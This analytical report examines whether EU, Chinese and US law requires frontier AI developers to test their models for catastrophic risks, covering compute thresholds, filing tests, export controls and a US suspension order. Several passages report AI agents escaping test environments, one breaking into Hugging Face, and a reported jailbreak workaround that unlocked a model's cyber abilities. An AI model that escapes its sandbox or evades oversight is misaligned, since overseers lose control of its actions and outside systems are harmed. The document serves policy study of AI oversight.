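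Signing does change how a company proves that it complies. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code. A company that hasn't signed must report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also get more requests for information and for access to test the model. Meta, which refused to sign, could therefore be supervised more closely than rivals that signed.

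Willingness is still worth recording in a separate column. xAI has few ties to the safety community, yet it signed the one chapter of the Code that deals with testing for catastrophic risk. It may have been going to test anyway, or it may have expected to have to comply and seen signing as the easiest way to do so. The signature fits both explanations. Separately, the safety community helped draft the Code, which complicates any attempt to credit the law alone.

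### The threshold in numbers

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the provider. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the time the model crossed the threshold, so a provider can't safely delay its tests by making an argument it expects to lose.

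Outsiders can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and, in training, about four more to correct the parameters. Only active parameters, the ones used for a given token, count. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design that uses a small part of the model for each token.

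Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. Setting the formula equal to 10^25 and solving for tokens gives

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13,

or about 34 trillion tokens. Large 4 would pass the threshold only if Mistral trained it on more than that. Such a large amount is plausible, since Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, but Mistral does not usually publish its token counts.

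The estimate leaves out training after the main run, which the Act counts because its threshold applies to cumulative compute. Such training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. If later training added 20% to Large 4's total, the model would reach the threshold at about 28 trillion tokens instead of 34 trillion. Developers publish even less about this stage than about the main run.

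A newer model can also need less compute than an older one. Mistral's large model of November 2024 had 123 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, so it would have crossed the threshold after training on about 13.6 trillion tokens. Large 3, released a year later, has 41 billion active parameters and would need about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral quite possibly had a model above the threshold and then replaced it with a better one below it. The older model also has until August 2027 to comply.

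Published figures for the Chinese developers allow only rough estimates:

- Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Later training would have to add almost half as much again to take the model over the line.
- DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its main model of late 2024, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The newer V4 would have to use about three times as much compute as V3 to reach the threshold, which is a large jump but an ordinary one between generations of models.
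- Alibaba's largest openly released Qwen3 model had 22 billion active parameters, which comes to about 4.8 × 10^24 at 36 trillion tokens. Its closed Max models are bigger. At the same number of tokens, one of them would pass the threshold with just over 46 billion active parameters.

A model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to qualify, but one trained with less can still qualify on its capabilities. The Commission would probably have to designate such a model, because its developer has little reason to volunteer. This matters most for the Chinese developers, whose models can do well on benchmarks with relatively little compute. Article 51 also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. A higher threshold could resolve the doubt about several of these developers by removing the presumption that their models qualify.

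### For whom the duty is certain, doubtful or absent

The table combines these estimates with the signatures. It covers the developer's duty under Article 55 to test the named model, but does not show whether the developer met that duty.

| Developer and model | Signed the Code | Duty to test under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | In full | Practically certain |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | In full | Practically certain |
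| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | In full | Practically certain |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Safety chapter only | Very likely |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No | Very likely, once available in the EU |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | Doubtful |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | Doubtful |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | Probably absent |
| Mistral, Large 3 | In full | Probably absent |

The best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic provide models with systemic risk is that both have reported incidents to the AI Office under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires these reports only from providers of such models. Google's models compete directly with theirs, so it would be very surprising if Google's flagship did not also qualify as a model with systemic risk.

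Meta passed the threshold in 2024. It trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which had 405 billion parameters, all of them active, on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Muse Spark's total is probably similar, but this is not certain because developers have become more efficient. xAI's entry is also an inference, based more on Grok's place among the leading models than on xAI's signature.

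Large 3's entry rests mainly on Mistral's own classification. Mistral has a stake in that classification, but the compute estimate makes it believable. Large 4 would need a separate row marked "doubtful".

The doubtful entries could change quickly. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. An observer should check that list before relying on any estimate of compute.

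### What a breach could cost

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. As a formula,

maximum fine = max(3% of turnover, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could have to pay up to 600 million. One with a turnover of 100 million could have to pay up to 15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the maximum is proportionally much higher for a small developer. The actual amount would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

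The Commission can also test a model itself and restrict access to it in the EU. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with many European customers, losing them could cost more than the fine. Restricting access would hurt a developer much less if it gives its weights away and earns little in Europe, because people who had already downloaded the model could keep their copies. It could also be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no European office or assets. The same duty therefore probably puts less pressure on DeepSeek or Z.ai than on OpenAI.

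The evidence in the record ends on 3 June 2026, before these powers took effect. In the Act's first year, the duty to test was already binding, but the Commission could not yet impose fines for breaking it. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't carried out every commitment at once. A developer that skipped its tests in early 2026 therefore risked a later penalty, and any pressure it felt came mainly from anticipating that penalty. A separate comparison is needed to determine whether developers changed their testing around the EU dates.

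### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the date as 24 August. A legal briefing published on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* was online by 26 August and described the requests as sent that week. The 29th was also a Saturday. The later date may come from a post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend.

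One set of requests covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and a second covered copyright and training data. Sources disagree about how many companies received each set. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about ten companies received the safety requests and about twenty received the copyright requests. Mondaq's briefing reports more than thirty for copyright alone. Virkkunen's figures fit better with the total the Commission confirmed on 1 September, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported as more than thirty firms.

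Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms received requests, but she didn't name the Chinese firms or say whether their requests concerned safety or copyright. A safety request would suggest that the AI Office believes a Chinese developer has a model with systemic risk. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, so receiving one wouldn't indicate a duty to test. Until the Commission publishes more, the requests aren't enough reason to move DeepSeek or Alibaba out of the doubtful group.

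Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that all the companies had replied to the safety questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. If those companies included Chinese firms, then Chinese firms too were willing to answer a European regulator, though answering questions takes far less work than running tests.

At the same briefing, Virkkunen described using outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, but the explicit requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code. The Commission apparently regards outside testing as part of the state of the art, and it sent guidance on such testing with the August requests. If the courts accept this view, Meta will have to meet much the same standard as the one in the Code, which it declined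 to sign. Meta could reply that a voluntary code can't add to what the law requires.

The Commission's first serious dispute with developers is about models that escaped from tests. During the summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU was investigating both companies by mid-October. Lawyers were contesting whether the Act applied at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, The Next Web, 2026).

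The lawyers have a reasonable argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act will apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

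On this reading, a developer that keeps a dangerous model in its laboratory would have no clear duty under EU law to test it until the model escaped, when testing would be too late to prevent the harm. This gap matters less for the models in the record, because their developers had released all of them. A provider has to meet Article 55 from the day its model reaches the EU market, and it can hardly do so without testing beforehand.

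On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices. Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said the Commission could still open formal investigations, so the "investigations" in October's headlines were probably requests for information. Press coverage up to early December 2026 shows no fine or formal case against any provider of a general-purpose model.

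*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urge the Commission to go further and use its full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the amount of compute. For a developer close to 10^25 operations, the compute it declares largely determines whether it has to test.

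## Working out exposure to Chinese law

It is doubtful whether EU law obliges DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai to test their models for catastrophic risks. In China, though, all three must pass a detailed safety assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Most of the assessment concerns what a model says, and its scored tests don't cover loss of control or help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### Which services the rules reach

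The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt, so a Chinese developer has no duties under the Measures if it trains a dangerous model and uses it only in-house.

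DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all run public services in China, so the Measures apply to them. It is less clear whether the Measures apply to a developer that only posts its weights for download, because they regulate services. But the 2024 guidance on the assessment told companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. An unfiled open model would therefore be hard to sell to Chinese businesses.

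The other six developers in the record have little exposure to Chinese law. Under Article 20, the authorities can take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. Blocking is a weak threat to companies that earn their money outside China.

### Filing and penalties

Article 17 of the Interim Measures adds duties for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which normally include chatbots open to everyone. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, they also file the service itself, with an assessment report, before opening it to the public. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and ask about its training data and algorithms, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. Outsiders therefore see little of what a developer tells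 its regulator, as in the EU.

Any fines under Article 21 come from other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue warnings or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The maximum penalty of 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover comes from the law on personal information, so a company would risk it by mishandling people's data rather than by failing to check whether its model helps with weapons.

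For a consumer chatbot, losing access to the market is probably the stronger threat. The authorities do enforce rules on content. According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the cyberspace regulator took action this year against apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated material.

### The test a service has to pass

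The Measures don't explain how to do the assessment. The details come from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, whose guidance bears the number TC260-003. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography;
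- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and breaches of privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services, such as medical information.

Its successor is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same 31 risks and main figures. A provider builds three banks of questions and tests the model on a random sample from each.

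| What the test measures | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The bank of 2,000 must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The provider can divide the rest as it likes, and must update the banks at least once a month.

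The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender and health, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. TC260 required three checks of the share of acceptable answers, by human reviewers, keywords and a classifier (a model trained to sort content). The 2025 standard requires a human check and a technical one. The 90% pass mark applies to each check.

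Both documents define a model's answers as its output before any further processing. This makes the test stricter than tests that allow an output filter, such as the French-language benchmark of Mistral's 2024 model. But the provider tests the model with its refusal training intact, so the score doesn't measure what the model can do.

### Who checks the answers

Under the 2024 document, a provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For each requirement, it records whether the service conforms and attaches evidence. If the provider does the assessment itself, the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legality must sign the report. The legal representative may also fill one of the other two roles.

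Failing one requirement doesn't automatically end the process. The provider has to explain why it failed, and can argue that a different measure achieves the same effect. The report then concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements, and the authorities decide how to proceed.

A random sample of 1,000 answers measures the acceptable rate to within about two percentage points, so a developer is unlikely to pass by luck. A bigger weakness is that the developer writes the questions and may also mark the answers. The standards set the number and subjects of the questions but not their difficulty. A developer could fill its question bank with crude requests that any model would refuse, though at some risk, because officials can inspect the service themselves.

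The developers know these rules well. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) helped draft the 2024 document, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard.

### Why passing says little about frontier risk

The 2024 document mentioned frontier risks in its fourth chapter. Providers were to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so a provider could pass without reporting anything on those dangers.

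The 2025 standard, which companies now use for filing, has no such passage and covers frontier risks less than the text it replaced. Its drafters may have thought that long-term risks belonged in other documents.

A provider could include questions about weapons in its bank, for instance under terrorism or national security. But the pass marks are averages, which suit offensive or unlawful content better than catastrophic risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 20 questions makes up 1% of the score. A model could fail every question on nine such risks and still score about 91% if its other answers were acceptable. The total would not show whether biological weapons were one of the nine.

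The refusal test has a similar weakness. Suppose that a model answers 5% of the requests that it should refuse, which is just good enough to pass. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 30 versions of a request would get at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79.

Real attempts are not independent, but persistence clearly helps. One bad answer does limited harm for most of the 31 risks, but one that gives instructions for making a pathogen could do much more.

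### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

The "T" in GB/T marks the 2025 standard as recommended, so the obligation comes from the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, described the 2024 document as setting a clear standard for that assessment. The 2025 standard likewise states that it supports filing and can serve as a reference for regulators. A company that wants to file therefore has a strong reason to follow the 2025 standard, because otherwise it would have to persuade officials that another method was just as good.

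The EU's Code of Practice works in much the same way for companies that have signed it. But it specifies frontier risks, and the Chinese standard's list of 31 risks does not directly include any of them.

Some parts of the Chinese standard are more binding than others. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the pass marks for refusals are now in an appendix labelled "for reference". In a note to its English translation of the 2025 standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

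This also shows that a rule on frontier risks would work only if a binding procedure required evidence about those risks. Naming a danger in a recommended document has little force on its own. The 2024 document's warning about weapons was not tied to such a procedure, though the rest of the document was.

### Documents that name frontier risks without binding anyone

Chinese regulators have addressed frontier risks in published frameworks. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* traces the subject to an AI safety framework of September 2024, prepared under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. That framework said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, of September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing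 loss of control". It also warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is guidance, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

The draft standard from Shanghai also names weapons and self-replication, but it requires tests only for cyberattack. Even a final version would be a recommended standard, so it would put pressure on developers mainly if officials started asking for its tests during filing.

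In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This comes closer to addressing frontier risk than anything in the filing test, but a developer could comply by building better monitoring without measuring whether its model can evade it. Neither news account mentions a required test or a penalty.

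The Future of Life Institute's finding that no binding national rule addressed frontier risks therefore looks right for June 2026, when its evidence ends.

### What has changed since June 2026

Most of the later developments are plans. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. The Standard quotes Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, as saying it would be the first of its kind in the world. A mandatory standard that included tests for evading control would change the legal position of all three Chinese developers more than any framework has. The cyberspace regulator is clearly aware of the subject, since one of its senior officials warned on 1 September about advanced models that get out of test environments and attack real systems.

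Other work is broader or targets different problems. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported in July on a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarises press reports from early November about planned standards that would cover AI development as well as use, but gives no timetable. Rules on development could close the gap for models a company uses only in-house.

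Mills also reports that the regulator published a version 3.0 of its framework in September, extending it to agents and open models. This is plausible, since both earlier versions came out in September, but NDTV's mid-September account mentions only those two. Even if version 3.0 exists, it is probably guidance, like the earlier versions.

*模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of November's AI news by the state news agency Xinhua, mentions no new binding rule on frontier risks. It does report that China is working with other countries to draft an international standard on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

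### The export rules

The most important change came through trade law. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, counts 23 that concern AI. One entry would ban the export of AI that is very successful at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) or copying itself. These are frontier risks, and Colville says each entry on the list comes with technical benchmarks.

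A separate entry would require a licence to export the most advanced models. By Colville's account, a model would qualify if it met any one of three criteria:

- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it ranks in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* gives a narrower reading, in which a large model would also need to have been trained on data important to national security or the economy. GLM-5's estimated training compute is far below the third of these levels, but it could still qualify through its ranking.

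The list is only a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the ministries put one requirement into effect immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including sales and licensing abroad. To know whether it has to register, a developer may need to know how well its model writes malicious code or escapes from a sandbox. Since October, a binding Chinese rule has therefore given some developers a practical reason to run frontier risk tests, though it doesn't require them to.

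The effect may be small. According to The Straits Times, the proposal would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports that involve open-source AI could get automatic licences. Because the rules concern exports, a developer could also offer an equally dangerous model within China without any additional test.

Developers also have an incentive to avoid learning whether their models can escape a sandbox. A developer that reports strong sandbox escape could lose the right to sell its model abroad, so it may test half-heartedly or keep the results to itself. The EU duty creates less of this problem because providers must test even if they would prefer not to know. If the Chinese ban becomes final, it could therefore increase private testing while reducing disclosure.

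The table compares the main Chinese documents as of early December 2026, except for the Shanghai draft, whose entry dates from mid-2026.

| Document | Legal force | Frontier risks it names | Frontier risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Binding | None | None |
| TC260-003 | Guidance used for filing, now succeeded | Weapons, malware, deception, self-replication | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, used for filing | None | None |
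| Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Weapons, loss of control | None |
| Shanghai draft | Draft of a recommended standard | Weapons, cyberattack, deception, self-replication | Cyberattack only |
| Policy on agents | Government policy | "Operational loss of control" | None reported |
| Export-control list | Draft, with binding registration | Malicious code, sandbox escape, self-replication | Indirect, to classify a model |

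### Who tests Chinese models for frontier risks

Outside organisations do test Chinese models for frontier risks. The largest published Chinese effort comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese and American models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, automated AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Each area has a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk.

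No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyberattack or automated AI research. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. The models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5. But they show that researchers in China have the skills and freedom to run and publish such tests.

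Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform in November 2025. Its first report covered 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe, and four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The platform measures both what a model can do and how safely it behaves. It compares many models on the same tests, which developers' own reports rarely do, but it can't examine each model as closely as a developer can.

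The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also runs a series of safety benchmarks for large models. It began in 2024 with tests of content, data security and ethics, so the early rounds were closer to the filing test than to frontier risk testing.

Foreign testers have examined Chinese models too. NDTV reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Open weights make such testing easier because outsiders can run a model without asking its developer and can remove its refusals before testing it.

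None of this counts as testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, because the record covers what developers do. Outside tests after release also come too late to stop a developer from publishing the weights. But they weaken one excuse for not testing, because they show that a Chinese developer that wanted to test for frontier risks could find methods and skilled testers in China.

### Voluntary pledges

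Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to assess severe risks, decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Z.ai still had not published a framework, so it missed the part of the pledge that outsiders can check. Mistral also signed and has no framework, so this failure isn't limited to companies under Chinese law. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

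All three Chinese developers were among the 17 companies that endorsed a set of safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. These include testing models by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, having staff responsible for safety, and being open about what models can do and where they fall short. It is hard to say whether the companies kept these commitments. A developer could reasonably claim that its filing tests satisfy the commitment to test, because the wording could cover tests for unlawful content. The empty rows in the record suggest that none of the three has been open about its models' dangerous capabilities.

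Pledges of this kind are therefore poor evidence of frontier risk testing, though slightly better evidence of law's influence. Three companies endorsed general commitments and faced a strict filing test, and the detailed public evidence of their work mainly covers what the market and the filing rules reward.

### Do they test without publishing?

The simplest reading is that Chinese developers test for the risks named in the rules and do little about others. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index fit this loosely. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- for current harms, the area closest to Chinese regulation, and an F for risk assessment. xAI, which faces no such filing test, did worse on current harms (F) than on risk assessment (D-). DeepSeek fits less well, because it faces the same law as Z.ai and Alibaba but received only a D- for current harms. The Institute says that the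 ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect their regulatory environment.

Chinese developers may instead test for frontier risks and keep the results private. DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Z.ai ran a final round of safety evaluations on GLM-5 but published no details. The Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Staff who write thousands of hostile questions for regulatory filing could easily write some about pathogens. A company might well keep quiet about a dangerous result in a country where a regulator can suspend its service.

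Some evidence points the other way. Chinese developers publish long technical reports with dozens of benchmark scores, so they aren't secretive in general. According to Mint, Moonshot began a review after outside researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to produce biological weapons. This suggests that any tests Moonshot had run for this risk hadn't led to strong enough protections, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot had never tested, since safeguards can fail after testing. Moonshot isn't one of the nine developers, so this is only indirect evidence about the other three.

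The three companies have probably done some frontier risk testing in private, at least for cyberattack, where a capable model is also a selling point. They probably have not tested on the scale of Anthropic or Meta, because that would take outside experts and months of work, which would be hard to hide completely. Chinese law probably did not cause any testing they did before June 2026, since a developer could file its service without testing for these risks. If a frontier risk test appeared in their reports after October 2026, the reason for it would be harder to identify, because the export rules could be the cause.

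## Working out exposure to United States law

All five developers that disclosed frontier risk tests belong to American companies, but no standing federal rule requires any of them to test. The federal government has relied on reporting, voluntary access and, in June 2026, an order that took a model off the market. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

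### From a reporting duty to voluntary access

The federal government came closest to imposing a testing duty with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large models report to the government, including the results of red-team tests. These covered whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or replicate itself. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California later used (DLA Piper, 2025).

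The order was binding, but it mainly required developers to report test results rather than run tests. Until official guidance on red-teaming was ready, developers had to hand over the results of any relevant tests they had run, so a developer that had run none had nothing to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any of the nine models in the record came out, so it could have affected their testing only through habits that developers had already formed.

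Government testing continued by agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a testing centre in the Commerce Department access to their major models before and after release. The centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. A company that withdraws from such an agreement faces no penalty, and an agreement does not guarantee that every model will be tested and the test disclosed. OpenAI named CAISI as a tester of GPT-5.5, but Anthropic did not name it for Claude Opus 4.7.

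### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

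Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington advisory firm, while some in the industry wanted 14.

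The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer could take part without adding anything to the public record of its testing.

A voluntary framework can still put pressure on developers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order has no penalties for staying out of the framework, but suggests that companies that do so may be worse placed to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. It also advises developers to start assessing their models' cyber capabilities themselves, to prepare for the government's benchmarks. A company that followed this advice would be testing because of the order, although the order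 doesn't require it to.

The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But officials keep whatever powers other laws give them, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

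The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Outsiders can't settle this dispute because the government published neither the order nor its evidence.

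The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips for China, but had never imposed such a broad restriction this way. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. If Just Security is right, the government used a power meant for weapons of mass destruction to respond to a reported concern about hacking.

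On 27 June, Fortune (2026) reported that the department had restored some access to Mythos 5. The controls ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in exchange:

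- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department said it could restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. Anthropic had been cooperating with the government voluntarily, but it now risks a penalty if it stops. No other developer is known to be in this position. But the published terms don't specify a test that Anthropic has to run. Anthropic later described working more closely with the government on new testing before release.

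Sobhan also reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI may have found the request harder to refuse because it had just seen the government impose controls on a competitor.

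### How the power to stop a release can lead to testing

A government that can stop a release gives developers a reason to test even if no law requires it. Let p₀ be the probability that the government suspends a model if the developer hasn't tested it, and p₁ the probability if it has. If a suspension would cost the developer L and the tests cost C, testing pays for itself when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

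If a suspension would cost a developer 500 million dollars and testing would lower the probability of a suspension from 10% to 6%, the developer should be willing to spend up to 20 million dollars on tests. These numbers are invented, but withdrawing a leading commercial model would clearly be expensive.

The incentive disappears if testing doesn't make a suspension less likely, and the Fable 5 case suggests that testing may not. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. The American government suspended the model even though none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful capabilities.

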